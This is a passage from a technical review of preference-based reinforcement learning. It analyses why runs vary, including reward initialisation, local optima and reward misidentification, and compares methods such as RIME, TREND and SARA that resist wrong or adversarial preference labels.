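SAC, the learner in PEBBLE, also squashes its actions with tanh, so the same failure is possible in preference learning. But SAC rewards randomness in the policy, which works against extreme outputs, and most preference experiments use joint positions and speeds instead of images. The 2021 results show that one easily fixed fault can cause most of the variance in policy training, but they don't measure how much it contributes to PEBBLE's variance. Christiano and colleagues observed that training varied more with labels than with the true reward,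 which suggests that policy training doesn't explain all of the variance.

### Small differences at the start

A new reward network has random weights, so its first predictions are arbitrary. After a handful of labels, they are still arbitrary wherever the labels provide little information. An agent that maximises these predictions moves to regions where they happen to be high, and the buffer fills with clips from those regions. The program draws its questions from the buffer, so the answers mostly compare behaviours within those regions. A better region that appears in no clip keeps whatever value the initial weights gave it. Another run with a different seed may find that region in its first hour and get labels on it, after which the two runs learn from different data.

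Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of initial rewards on small grids, where they could print the predicted reward of every cell. Standard methods draw the initial weights uniformly from a range, but the resulting rewards were high in some cells and low in others, in a pattern that changed with the seed. The agent had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right, and it did much better when the initial rewards happened to rise towards the goal than when they rose in other directions.

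Their remedy uses the exploration phase that PEBBLE already has. After that phase and before the first label, they train the reward network to output the same constant for every state the agent has visited:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{s} \big\lVert \hat r(s) - \epsilon \big\rVert$$

With $\epsilon = 0.4$, almost every cell in the grid then had a predicted reward of 0.4. This step is done once and requires a little computation but no labels. It removes the accidental peaks in predicted reward, and the constant doesn't affect the comparisons.

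Verma and Kambhampati also tried setting all the weights to zero, which makes the initial rewards equally flat. Those runs varied little but performed poorly, probably because a network of zeros passes no signal between its layers. Training can change only the constant term in its output, and that term cancels out of every comparison, so the network can't learn from the labels.

On the 7 × 7 grid, the constant initialisation gave higher returns than four alternatives and varied less than all of them except initialisation to zeros. These results average only three runs, which is very few for judging spread. With three runs per method, a standard test at the 5% level would find a significant difference between two methods' standard deviations only if one was more than six times the other. The agents also chose among four moves on a grid instead of setting joint forces. The mechanism is plausible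 for continuous control, but this experiment doesn't show how much of the variance on Walker or Quadruped comes from it.

The result is consistent with Bjorck and colleagues' finding that initial weights hardly matter. They varied the initial weights of the policy and critic but kept the true reward, so even a badly initialised policy received correct rewards. A badly initialised reward model, however, can steer the agent away from the experience that would correct the model.

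### Several agents to escape a local optimum

*PB²* includes an example of a run that gets stuck. In a navigation task on a flat map, two methods start from the same four labels and learn a reward that favours the upper left, although the best region is elsewhere. QPA, which collects labels on the current policy's behaviour, is still in the upper left after 20 labels. These labels cover only places the policy already visits, so they refine the reward there without correcting its errors elsewhere. By then, the population-based method has found a path to the best region.

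It trains three agents on one shared reward model. One of them, the anchor, maximises only the predicted reward. The other two also receive a bonus for being recognisable:

$$\hat r(s,a) + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}\big[R_i \ge 0.9\,R_{\text{anchor}}\big]\,\log q(i \mid s)$$

Here $q(i \mid s)$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that agent $i$ produced state $s$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the value used for locomotion, a state that the classifier attributes to the right agent with probability 0.9 reduces the agent's reward by 0.03, while a state that any of the three agents could equally have produced reduces it by 0.27. The bracketed condition applies the bonus only while the agent's predicted return is at least 90% of the anchor's, so that agents don't become different by performing badly. After each labelling session, the other two agents restart as copies of the anchor, and the bonus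 stays off until they have adapted to the new reward.

If local optima were a major cause of variance, a method that escapes them should have a smaller spread as well as a higher mean. In the navigation experiments, the population had a smaller standard deviation than QPA at six of eight label budgets and a larger one at the other two. With five runs per method, one standard deviation must be more than about 3.1 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, and only two of the differences were that large. On the map task with six labels, the population scored −141 ± 49 and QPA −285 ± 160. On PointMaze with eight labels, the population's runs were similar because they all did badly, with a return of 18.9 ± 3.6, the lowest mean of the five methods.

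The means also favour the population, but not conclusively. With four labels on the map task, the population's mean was 194 points higher than QPA's, with a 95% interval for the difference of about −7 to 395. On the Control Suite, with ten runs per condition and an error-free labeller, the two methods performed similarly. The population did better when the labeller answered at random on close pairs, which is stronger evidence about the quality of its questions than about local optima.

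*PB²* also tested a population without the bonus, in which each agent was trained on the reward from a different network in an ensemble. On the Control Suite, this population behaved much like QPA because the networks' predictions soon converged. Disagreement within an ensemble is therefore a poor guide to $\sigma_R$: the predictions can all agree in a region that none of the shared labels cover.

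### Accurate predictions and poor policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs, the usual check, can guarantee little about the policy trained on it. They took a trained expert for each task, replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, and recorded 324 episodes. They labelled all 52,326 pairs of these episodes using the true reward. They then fitted a reward model, trained a policy on it for a million steps, and compared that policy with one trained on the true reward. They averaged the results over three seeds.

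| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | True return: policy from labels | True return: policy from true reward | Success rates, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% and 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% and 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% and 97% |

The gaps are large enough for three seeds to establish them on at least the scratching task, where the policy trained from labels almost never succeeds.

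The accuracy figures are high partly because the pairs are easy. If the six noise levels were equally common, only about one pair in six would compare two episodes with the same noise level. In the rest, a model could usually pick the winner by noticing which robot moved more erratically. The 52,326 comparisons also reuse the same 324 episodes, so they contain much less information than as many comparisons of different behaviour would.

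The reward model's accuracy is also measured only on the recorded episodes, and training moves the policy away from them. In the Reacher data, states with a high reward had slightly higher joint speeds, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose the learned reward is minus the distance to the target plus 0.1 times the speed. If speeds in the data stay below 2, the speed term adds at most 0.2 per step and rarely changes which episode scores higher. A policy that reaches a speed of 50 earns 5 per step from that term and can score well without reaching the target. In Tien and colleagues' experiment, the arm learned to fold up and spin.

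In nearly all the recordings of the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front, so its position relative to the mouth and its distance from the mouth rose and fell together. The model rewarded a lower relative position, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the Reacher policy, but it couldn't help here because relative position is relevant to feeding.

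A larger reward network can make the mismatch worse. Tien and colleagues compared a small and a large network using EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions that ignores harmless differences such as scale. The large network was closer to the true reward on the recorded episodes (an EPIC distance of 0.21, against 0.23 for the small network) but further from it on the states visited during policy training (0.71 against 0.60).

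Scoring two policies with the reward model, the one trained on it and a good one trained on the true reward, shows whether the reward model or policy training failed. In all three tasks, the bad policy received the higher learned reward, for example 45.0 against 3.4 on Reacher, so policy training had worked and the reward model was wrong. On HalfCheetah with 52,326 pairs, the learned reward was 191 for the policy trained on it and 816 for the good policy. The reward model ranked the two policies correctly, but policy training had not found the better behaviour. With only 780 pairs, the reward model was wrong. The cause of variance on a task can therefore shift from the reward model to policy training as the number of labels grows.

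Policies trained on the same reward model can perform differently depending on how long training lasts. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that optimising an imperfect reward often improves true performance up to a critical point and then lowers it, and derives a rule for stopping before the decline. Two policies trained on the same reward model could reach that point at different steps, so if both are scored at a fixed step, one might still be improving while the other has already declined.

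One remedy is to label the strange new behaviour as it appears, as online methods do. Tien and colleagues tried this by repeatedly sampling ten episodes from the latest policy, comparing them with one another and with the old data, and continuing to train both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, accuracy was still high but true performance was still poor. The large stock of old data may have diluted the new episodes, so this is weaker evidence against methods like PEBBLE, which build their whole dataset during training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, by Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, proposes choosing which comparisons to label by using the model's uncertainty and the assumption that preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C).

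### Freezing the reward and starting again

An online agent and its reward model are trained together, and a learning curve shows only their combined performance. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) separated them. They ran preference learning on HalfCheetah with 2,000 simulated labels, froze the final reward model, and trained new agents on it from random initial weights with the same algorithm, SAC. For each setting they produced ten reward models and trained five new agents on each. This design can separate the variance between reward models from the variance between agents trained on the same reward model, but they plotted a pooled mean with a 90% band and did not separate the two.

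One experiment kept the number of labels fixed and varied how long the original agent trained between its 50 labelling sessions, from 20,000 steps (one million in total) to 160,000 (eight million). As expected, longer training gave the original agents higher returns, but new agents trained with the resulting reward models did worse. Someone who saw only the original agents' learning curves would therefore choose the longest training and get the reward models that were worst for training new agents.

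McKinney and colleagues suggest that the choice of clips explains this. An agent that trains for 160,000 steps between sessions runs well most of the time, so most of its labels compare good running with slightly better running. The shorter schedule produced clips across the whole range from bad to good. A new agent starts by flailing, and a reward model trained with few labels on flailing can't guide it. The original agent no longer needed that guidance because it had already learned to run under earlier versions of the reward model.

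A second experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with two rooms, where agents earned reward by staying in one of them. The original agents rarely visited the other room, so the labels did little to constrain the reward predicted there. With a single reward network, some of the new agents did much better than the original ones, and almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. With an ensemble of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original, because averaging the networks' predictions flattened accidental peaks in the rarely visited room. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five, so ordinary learning curves would have shown no benefit from the ensemble.

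Both findings come from simple settings. HalfCheetah's reward is nearly a linear function of what the agent observes. McKinney and colleagues caution that what helps in these settings may not help on harder tasks. In another small grid, longer training did not harm the new agents.

A good reply to this is that an online system may never need to retrain. The run ends with a policy, and if the policy walks, its owner can throw the reward model away. McKinney and colleagues accept this for anyone who only needs adequate behaviour in the exact training environment, though they would call such a method policy learning, not reward learning. Most published scores are average returns for the original agent, so they remain valid even if the reward model couldn't train a second one.

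It stops working when someone wants to use the learned reward with a better algorithm, a larger network or a changed robot. Offline methods that fit a reward model first always train a new policy on a frozen reward, so the retraining test is their normal procedure. Some online methods retrain too. *DAPPER* trains a new policy from scratch after every update of the reward model, because a policy that continued from the previous one would tend to repeat its behavior.

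*DAPPER* repeatedly trains a new policy from scratch on a simulated four-legged robot. After each policy converges, the labeller answers ten more questions comparing it with earlier ones. Over five runs per condition, this method reached a target posture with fewer labels than methods that kept a single policy. The advantage remained when the labeller could tell every pair apart, so easier questions don't fully explain it. Retraining alone wasn't enough either, because without a bonus for behaviour that a labeller could distinguish, the new policies sometimes jumped to new postures but tended to settle in local optima. The reward model has to guide an untrained policy after every ten questions, so one with labels only on good walking would probably fail long before the final evaluation.

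## Randomly wrong labels and methods that resist them

A wrong label trains the reward model to score the worse clip higher. In the simplest case, every label has the same chance of being reversed, whatever the clips show. Most methods for coping with wrong labels were designed for this case and tested on it.

### Six simulated labellers

B-Pref, the 2021 benchmark by Lee and colleagues, tests agents with six labellers. All six are settings of one program, which prefers the first of two segments with probability

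$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^2_t\right)}$$

Here $r^1_t$ and $r^2_t$ are the true rewards at step $t$ of the two segments, and $H$ is the number of steps in each. The rationality constant $\beta$ controls how reliably the labeller picks the better segment, and $\gamma$ controls how much the labeller favours the end of a segment. The program also has a flip rate, a threshold for skipping a question and a threshold for declaring a tie.

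| Labeller | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | β → ∞, γ = 1, no flips or thresholds | Always prefers the larger total reward |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Often errs on close pairs, rarely on lopsided ones |
| Mistaken | Flip rate of 10% | Reverses a tenth of its answers at random |
| Skipping | Skip threshold above 0 | Gives no answer if both totals are below the threshold |
| Equal | Tie threshold above 0 | Declares a tie if the totals differ by less than the threshold |
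| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Gives later steps more weight |

Each imperfect labeller differs from the perfect one in a single setting. The short-sighted labeller, for example, puts about 65% of the weight on the last 10 steps of a 50-step segment.

Because reward scales differ between tasks, Lee and colleagues tied both thresholds to the agent's current performance. Each is a tenth of the current policy's average reward over one segment. On Walker, a policy with an average return of 600 earns about 30 per 50-step segment, so the equal labeller labels two segments as tied when their total rewards differ by less than 3.

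The stochastic labeller uses the same $\beta$ on every task, so its error rate depends on the scale of the task's rewards. If two segments' total rewards differ by 1, it picks the worse one 27% of the time. If every reward were ten times larger, the same two segments would differ by 10 and it would err about once in 22,000 answers. The error rate can also change within a run, since an untrained agent's segments often all earn close to zero reward. A fixed flip rate avoids both problems, and most later studies use one.

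### What random flips do to the labels

Write $e$ for the flip rate and $P$ for the probability that an unflipped label favours the first segment. The recorded label favours that segment either because it should and no flip occurred, or because it shouldn't and a flip did:

$$P_{\text{obs}} = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = (1-2e)P + e$$

At a flip rate of 30%, a probability of 0.88 becomes 0.65 and one of 0.12 becomes 0.35. As long as the flip rate is below 50%, the better segment still wins more than half the time, so enough labels would reveal the right order. At 50% every pair looks even, and above 50% the order reverses. (The 2017 assumption that labellers answer at random 10% of the time corresponds to a flip rate of 5%, because half of the random answers are right by luck.)

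*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tests the effect of label noise with 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which differed from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend was the same as with clean labels, though the fit was slightly less tight, and the paper's theory predicts that noisy labels need more comparisons before the trend appears. The errors came from the Bradley–Terry model, so they fell mostly on closely matched pairs, where they do less harm than random flips. Continuous-control experiments also use far fewer labels, usually between a few hundred and a few tens of thousands.

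Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity, shows how many more labels are needed. Here the unknown is the difference between two segments' total rewards. A label with flip rate $e$ carries this fraction of a clean label's information:

$$(1-2e)^2 \,\frac{P(1-P)}{P_{\text{obs}}(1-P_{\text{obs}})}$$

For near-even pairs, the second factor is close to 1, so the fraction is about $(1-2e)^2$. At a flip rate of 30%, the fraction is about 0.16, so 1,000 labels are worth about 160 clean ones.

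| Flip rate | Clean labels that 1,000 are worth, near-even pairs | The same, pairs with P = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 640 | 430 |
| 20% | 360 | 190 |
| 30% | 160 | 74 |
| 40% | 40 | 17 |

The approximation is therefore too optimistic for lopsided pairs. It also assumes that the labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model, but the perfect labeller in most experiments does not. A clean label from a perfect labeller determines the order of a pair and carries up to one bit of information. If 30% of labels are flipped at random, each carries at most 0.12 bits.

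The formula also assumes that the reward model accounts for the flip rate. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit does not, so flipped labels shrink the differences it learns. At a flip rate of 30%, the labels favour one segment over another at most 70% of the time, so a true difference of 2 looks like 0.63 and a difference of 20 like only 0.85. The formula also treats the pairs as fixed in advance, whereas in online training a wrong label can change the agent's behaviour and therefore the segments that come next.

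### What B-Pref found

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and Preference PPO with all six labellers on Walker, Quadruped, Button Press and Sweep Into, with ten runs per condition. Both methods did fairly well with the perfect, equal and skipping labellers, but often performed poorly with the mistaken and stochastic ones. Flipping 10% of the labels was enough to cause this poor performance.

In B-Pref, the equal and skipping labellers led to better results on Quadruped than the perfect one. A likely reason is that a perfect labeller picks a winner even when two segments are almost equally good, which trains the reward model to score them differently, while a tie trains it to score them alike. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with five runs in *RIME*. PEBBLE's return on Quadruped was 620 with the perfect labeller, 743 with the equal one and 776 with the skipping one.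 Both gains are in the same direction as in B-Pref, but the 95% interval for the larger one is about −80 to 392, which includes zero.

### Softer labels and other losses

Label smoothing is a standard remedy for wrong labels in image classification. It replaces a label of 1 with 0.95 and a label of 0 with 0.05, which keeps the model's predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues tried it with PEBBLE on Walker, using 500 labels from the mistaken labeller, and found only marginal gains across five runs.

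This may be because smoothing weakens a correct label's push by a larger proportion than a wrong label's. If the model gives the first segment a probability of 0.88, smoothing reduces the push of a correct label from 0.12 to 0.07 and that of a wrong label from 0.88 to 0.83. The wrong label's push is then about 12 times as strong as the correct label's, up from about seven times.

Lee and colleagues cite the 2017 method as a precedent, but Christiano and colleagues changed the prediction rather than the label. They assumed that answers are occasionally random, so a label that contradicts a very confident prediction can be attributed to chance and has almost no effect on training. With label smoothing, such a label still has nearly its full effect.

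If the flip rate is known, another correction is available. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it for language models trained directly on preferences, but the algebra also applies to a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label}) - e\,\mathcal{L}(\text{reversed label})}{1-2e}$$

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the clean label. At a flip rate of 30%, it is 1.75 times the loss on the recorded label minus 0.75 times the loss on the reversed label, so the correction also magnifies chance variation. At 50%, the correction divides by zero. The corrected loss also falls without limit as the model becomes more confident in any recorded label, including a wrong one, which is a danger when there are few labels.

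Other losses limit the influence of surprising labels and don't require knowing the flip rate. Mean absolute error, the distance between label and prediction, pushes the prediction equally hard whether the label is correct or wrong, with a strength of 0.105 in the example. t-CE, a truncated version of cross-entropy, caps the loss on any label at 2.08.

### RIME: keep, drop or flip

RIME adds a filter to PEBBLE. It relies on the observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so a label that the model finds very surprising is more likely to be wrong. At each update of the reward model, RIME proceeds as follows:

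1. It computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each stored label and the model's prediction. When a label names a winner, this equals its cross-entropy loss. In the running example, it is 0.13 for the expected label and 2.13 for the surprising one.
2. It keeps labels whose divergence is below a lower threshold, which it recalculates as training proceeds.
3. It reverses labels whose divergence is above 6.9, meaning that the model gave them a probability of less than one in a thousand.
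4. It leaves out the labels in between and trains on the rest.

The lower threshold is

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho + \beta_t\, s_{\text{KL}}$$

where $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels used in the previous update. If every correct label has a loss of at most $\rho$, the model gives the right answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$ (here $e$ is the base of the natural logarithm). A wrong label then has a loss of at least $-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})$, which the first two terms approximate. For $\rho = 0.5$, the exact bound is 0.93 and the approximation 0.94. The last term makes the filter more lenient when losses vary widely, as they do when the agent starts producing unfamiliar clips. Its weight $\beta_t$, which has nothing to do with the labeller's rationality constant, falls from 3 to 1 during training.

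A filter needs a reasonable reward model from the start, so RIME also changes the exploration phase. PEBBLE explores with an intrinsic reward for novelty, then begins the main phase with a new critic and an untrained reward model. Cheng and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply at this transition, especially with wrong labels. RIME trains the reward model during exploration to predict the intrinsic reward, scaled to between −1 and 1. It then carries the policy, critic and reward model over to the main phase, which Cheng and colleagues call a warm start.

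RIME was tested on six tasks at five label-flip rates of up to 30%, with ten runs per condition. The table averages over the five rates, and its standard deviations include the differences between them.

| Task | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 692 ± 193 | 838 ± 133 |
| Cheetah (return) | 605 ± 127 | 602 ± 96 |
| Quadruped (return) | 209 ± 107 | 416 ± 181 |
| Button Press (success, %) | 50 ± 30 | 86 ± 23 |
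| Sweep Into (success, %) | 19 ± 30 | 52 ± 43 |
| Hammer (success, %) | 26 ± 32 | 42 ± 42 |

Each figure comes from 50 runs, and RIME's lead is statistically significant on every task except Cheetah. Three methods designed to need fewer labels, SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net, had lower averages than PEBBLE on all six tasks. SURF averaged only 211 on Walker, perhaps because training on the reward model's own predictions reinforced errors from wrong labels.

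On Walker with 1,000 labels and 30% flips, the warm start and the filter helped much more together than separately. Over five runs, PEBBLE scored 431, the warm start alone 483, the filter alone 457 and the two together 741. On Button Press, the filter accounted for most of the gain, raising the success rate from 22% to 65%, and adding the warm start brought it to 80%.

Cheng and colleagues also compared RIME with simpler remedies at a flip rate of 30%. Adaptive denoising training (ADT) drops the labels with the largest losses, increasing the share it drops from zero to 30% over the course of training.

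| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press, % | Hammer, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 ± 157 | 125 ± 38 | 22 ± 14 | 9 ± 5 |
| With label smoothing | 425 ± 172 | 117 ± 32 | 28 ± 21 | 4 ± 2 |
| With mean absolute error | 453 ± 295 | 246 ± 22 | 71 ± 31 | 18 ± 27 |
| With t-CE | 548 ± 240 | 234 ± 47 | 36 ± 35 | 20 ± 31 |
| With ADT | 572 ± 247 | 295 ± 194 | 74 ± 21 | 38 ± 26 |
| RIME | 741 ± 139 | 301 ± 184 | 80 ± 28 | 59 ± 42 |

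Label smoothing again made almost no difference. ADT came close to RIME on Quadruped and Button Press, and none of RIME's four leads over ADT would be significant even with ten runs per method. However, ADT had an advantage because its 30% limit matched the true flip rate.

An independent test of RIME gave lower returns on Walker. Li and colleagues followed RIME's set-up with 1,000 labels and five runs, and measured returns of 633 at a flip rate of 20% and 363 at 30%, compared with the 894 and 741 that Cheng and colleagues had reported. Both gaps are too large to be chance, so the size of RIME's benefit on Walker is uncertain. On Quadruped at 30%, the two studies' returns are close (313 and 301). RIME's results are also weaker when labelling errors depend on what the clips show.

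### Can more labels make up for errors?

Cheng and colleagues varied both the label budget and the flip rate, so their results can be used to check the $(1-2e)^2$ rule. The Walker results below are averages over five runs, sorted by each budget's equivalent number of clean labels under this rule.

| Labels | Flip rate | Worth in clean labels | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30% | 80 | 230 | 493 |
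| 1,000 | 30% | 160 | 431 | 741 |
| 500 | 20% | 180 | 490 | 806 |
| 500 | 10% | 320 | 749 | 909 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 360 | 656 | 894 |

Returns rise with the clean equivalent except between the last two rows, where the reversal is well within what chance could produce. On Walker at these flip rates, wrong labels therefore have much the same effect as a smaller label budget.

The rule fails for PEBBLE on Button Press. PEBBLE succeeded 93% of the time with 10,000 labels at a flip rate of 10%, equivalent to 6,400 clean labels under the rule. It succeeded only 26% of the time with 20,000 labels at a flip rate of 20%, equivalent to 7,200. Lost information can't explain the drop, since the second set should be more informative. The reward model probably memorised wrong labels, and the second set had about four times as many. RIME, which leaves out many wrong labels, succeeded 100% and 93% of the time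 in the same two conditions.

The rule also fails at high flip rates. At a flip rate of 40%, RIME's return on Walker was 498 with 1,000 labels and only 555 with 10,000. By the rule, those 10,000 labels should be equivalent to 400 clean ones. But 1,000 labels at a flip rate of 20%, which should be equivalent to only 360, gave a return of 894. At 45%, RIME failed to learn the task even with 10,000 labels.

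### TREND: three models and a few demonstrations

A filter that uses one model to select labels can reinforce that model's mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) uses three reward models instead. In each batch, model 1 selects the 60% of labels on which its loss is smallest, and model 2 trains on them. Model 2 does the same for model 3, and model 3 for model 1. The three models start from different weights and receive the labels in different orders, so they are less likely to make the same errors.

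TREND also uses demonstrations: one for Button Press, two for Drawer Open and three for Hammer. Before any labelling, the policy learns to imitate them instead of going through PEBBLE's exploration phase. During the main phase, the demonstrations provide a training signal that wrong labels cannot corrupt. They make up half of each batch for training the policy at first, and a quarter after 50,000 steps.

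Huang and colleagues tested flip rates of 20%, 30% and 40% on these three tasks, with five runs each. TREND's success rate was above 80% on all three tasks, even at the 40% flip rate. It also beat versions of PEBBLE and RIME that had the same demonstrations.

On Button Press with 40% of labels wrong, PEBBLE failed completely. Exchanging labels among three models raised the success rate to about 40%. Adding a single demonstration raised it to about 90%, so the demonstration accounted for more than half of the improvement. On Hammer, training each model on the labels it selected itself worked better than PEBBLE but worse than exchanging labels.

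*Residual Reward Models* (2025) adds the learned reward to a prior reward that is available before training. On Button Press, this method was robust to B-Pref's stochastic labeller and a 10% flip rate.

### What filtering throws away

Both RIME and TREND treat a surprising label as a probable error, but some surprising labels are correct, and the model can learn the most from those. Suppose the model accurately estimates a 0.88 probability that the first segment is preferred, but the second is labeled as preferred. At a flip rate of 30%, such a label is correct 24% of the time. At 10%, it is correct 55% of the time, so a filter that drops these labels removes more correct ones than wrong ones.

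RIME's threshold on Walker settled at 0.97, so it drops labels like the one in the example, which has a loss of 2.13. On Button Press it settled at 0.71. A label's loss exceeds 0.71 when the reward model gives that label a probability below 49%, which includes practically every label that conflicts with the model's prediction. By then, the model is learning almost entirely from labels that match its existing predictions. If its predictions about a new kind of behaviour are confident but wrong, RIME can discard or reverse the labels that would correct them. These changes can be undone, because RIME checks every stored label again at the next update.

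The correct labels that TREND leaves out are easier to count. On Hammer at a flip rate of 40%, 60 of every 100 labels are correct. TREND selects 60 labels, of which about 80%, or 48, are correct. It therefore leaves out about 12 correct labels along with 28 wrong ones, which is a good trade. At a flip rate of 20%, however, it still keeps only 60 of every 100 labels, so it loses at least 20 of the 80 correct ones. Huang and colleagues found that performance could suffer if the share of labels kept was too high or too low. They suggest matching it to the estimated share of correct labels, which someone teaching a new task would have to guess.

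A badly set filter can be worse than no filter. On Walker with 30% flips, Cheng and colleagues replaced RIME's moving threshold with a fixed one of 0.5, and the return fell to 98, compared with 431 for PEBBLE without a filter. If the model gives both options in a pair a probability of 0.5, either label has a loss of 0.69, so this threshold drops every label on such a pair. Because correct and wrong labels have the same loss on these pairs, no filter based on loss can find the errors.

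### SARA: similarity to the preferred set

SARA, the offline method by Rajaram and colleagues, keeps every label but uses it only to sort segments into a preferred set and a rejected set, without recording which segment beat which. A neural network turns each segment into a list of numbers, and a second network combines the lists for a random subset of segments into one. Training makes the combined lists for two preferred subsets similar to each other and different from those for rejected subsets.

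The program then encodes the whole preferred set once. The reward at each step is the cosine similarity between this encoding and the encoding of the agent's trajectory so far. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A few mislabelled segments have little influence because they share few features with the rest of their set.

Rajaram and colleagues took human preference datasets of 100 to 500 pairs and flipped up to 40% of the labels. The table shows their average returns over the six main tasks, with eight runs per task, on a scale where 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. Preference Transformer learns a Bradley–Terry reward, and DPPO trains the policy without a reward model.

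| Added flips | SARA | Preference Transformer | Preference Transformer with ADT | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78 | 77 | 75 | 70 |
| 10% | 78 | 77 | 74 | 68 |
| 20% | 78 | 67 | 71 | 55 |
| 40% | 71 | 61 | 64 | 52 |

SARA has almost no lead over Preference Transformer until the flip rate reaches 20%. Its main advantage is that its average barely changes up to that point. Results on individual tasks vary much more. On one Hopper dataset, SARA's return at a 40% flip rate was 66 with a standard deviation of 29.

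When Rajaram and colleagues compared individual segments instead of whole sets and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward to those comparisons, the return on that dataset at 20% fell from 83 to 64. This supports their view that comparing whole sets makes SARA robust.

Discarding the pairings also loses information, because a mediocre segment that beat a poor one counts as preferred and a good segment that lost to a better one counts as rejected. On another Hopper dataset with no added label flips, DPPO scored 108 and SARA 80. Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge that Bradley–Terry models can do better when the labels are good.

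### Knowing who gave each label

If several people label clips, some are likely to make more mistakes than others. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, the 2026 extension of PEBBLE, learns one trust value per labeller, $\alpha_k$, together with the reward model:

$$P_k[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_k\,\Delta \hat r)}$$

Here $\Delta \hat r$ is the difference between the predicted total rewards of the two segments. If the labeller's parameter is positive, the labeller tends to agree with the learned reward, and if it is near zero, the answers look random. A negative parameter reverses the labeller's answers, so even someone who is consistently wrong provides useful information.

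The rule for near-even pairs shows how much knowing who gave each label could help. Suppose three of four labellers make no errors and the fourth answers at random. The overall flip rate is then 12.5%, and 1,000 labels are worth about 560 clean ones. Ignoring the fourth labeller leaves 750 clean labels. If the fourth labeller is instead always wrong, the flip rate is 25% and the 1,000 labels are worth 250 clean ones, but reversing that labeller's answers makes all 1,000 clean. If all four have the same flip rate, knowing who gave each label doesn't help.

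The method needs a majority of reliable labellers, because reversing the reward and every trust value leaves the predictions unchanged. In a synthetic test with 200 seeds, it always found the right direction for the reward with three reliable labellers and one random or adversarial one. With one reliable labeller and three adversarial ones, it always learned the reversed reward. When the reward model began with large random predictions instead of zeros, the method found the right direction in only 18% of runs with three reliable labellers and one random one.

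With four simulated labellers on two Control Suite and two Meta-World tasks, the method outperformed PEBBLE, RIME and MCP, which protects against wrong labels by generating additional preference data. Its advantage over RIME and MCP came when some labellers were adversarial, which is when reversing a labeller's answers helps most.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, also from 2026, reports an offline test on four Quadruped tasks, with five seeds and no information about who gave each label. As the flip rate approached 50%, all the preference-based methods got worse and the paper's new method's lead over DPPO shrank.

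## Label errors that depend on what the clips show

People are more likely to mislabel a pair when the two clips look alike, or when the detail that matters is hard to see. A simulated labeller with a fixed flip rate does not reproduce this pattern. Li and colleagues made the chance of a flip depend on the pair and tested how well RIME, which filters out labels to which the reward model assigns low probability, performs with such errors.

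### Errors that more labels can't fix

With enough labels, random flips at a rate below 50% average out, but errors concentrated on one kind of comparison may not. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels compare a robot that leans forward with one that stands upright. Random flips at a rate of 10% reverse about 10 of these labels, and the other 90 outweigh them. If the labeller instead gets all 100 wrong and everything else right, the overall error rate is still 10%, but the reward model learns to rank the two postures in the wrong order. Collecting ten times as many labels with the same errors would not correct this.

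The damage from a wrong label depends on how much the two clips differ in true reward. A labeller who errs only when the totals are within one point may put a clip worth 20 ahead of one worth 20.5, but will still rank both above a clip worth 10. Correct labels on pairs that differ widely preserve the overall ordering. A wrong label on a close pair also raises the reward model's loss only slightly. If the predicted totals differ by 0.1, the loss is 0.74 for a wrong label and 0.64 for a correct one, so the model can keep a sensible ordering without fitting the error.

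Pairs of clips with similar total reward matter more late in training, when most of a competent walker's clips have similar totals and further improvement depends on telling them apart. Clips can also look alike but differ greatly in reward. For example, a gripper's position may differ by only a centimetre between holding a drawer handle and being just above it.

Clustered errors are also harder to filter. On Walker, a wrong label on a near-even pair has too low a loss for RIME's filter to catch. If the wrong labels follow a consistent pattern, the network can learn it, and the correct labels then have the higher loss.

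### Eight kinds of structured error

Li and colleagues started with an error-free simulated labeller and reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of its answers, using eight different methods to choose which answers to reverse.

| Kind of error | Pairs most likely to get a wrong label |
|---|---|
| Distance | Clips with similar states and actions |
| Encoded distance | Clips that are similar after a neural network has compressed them |
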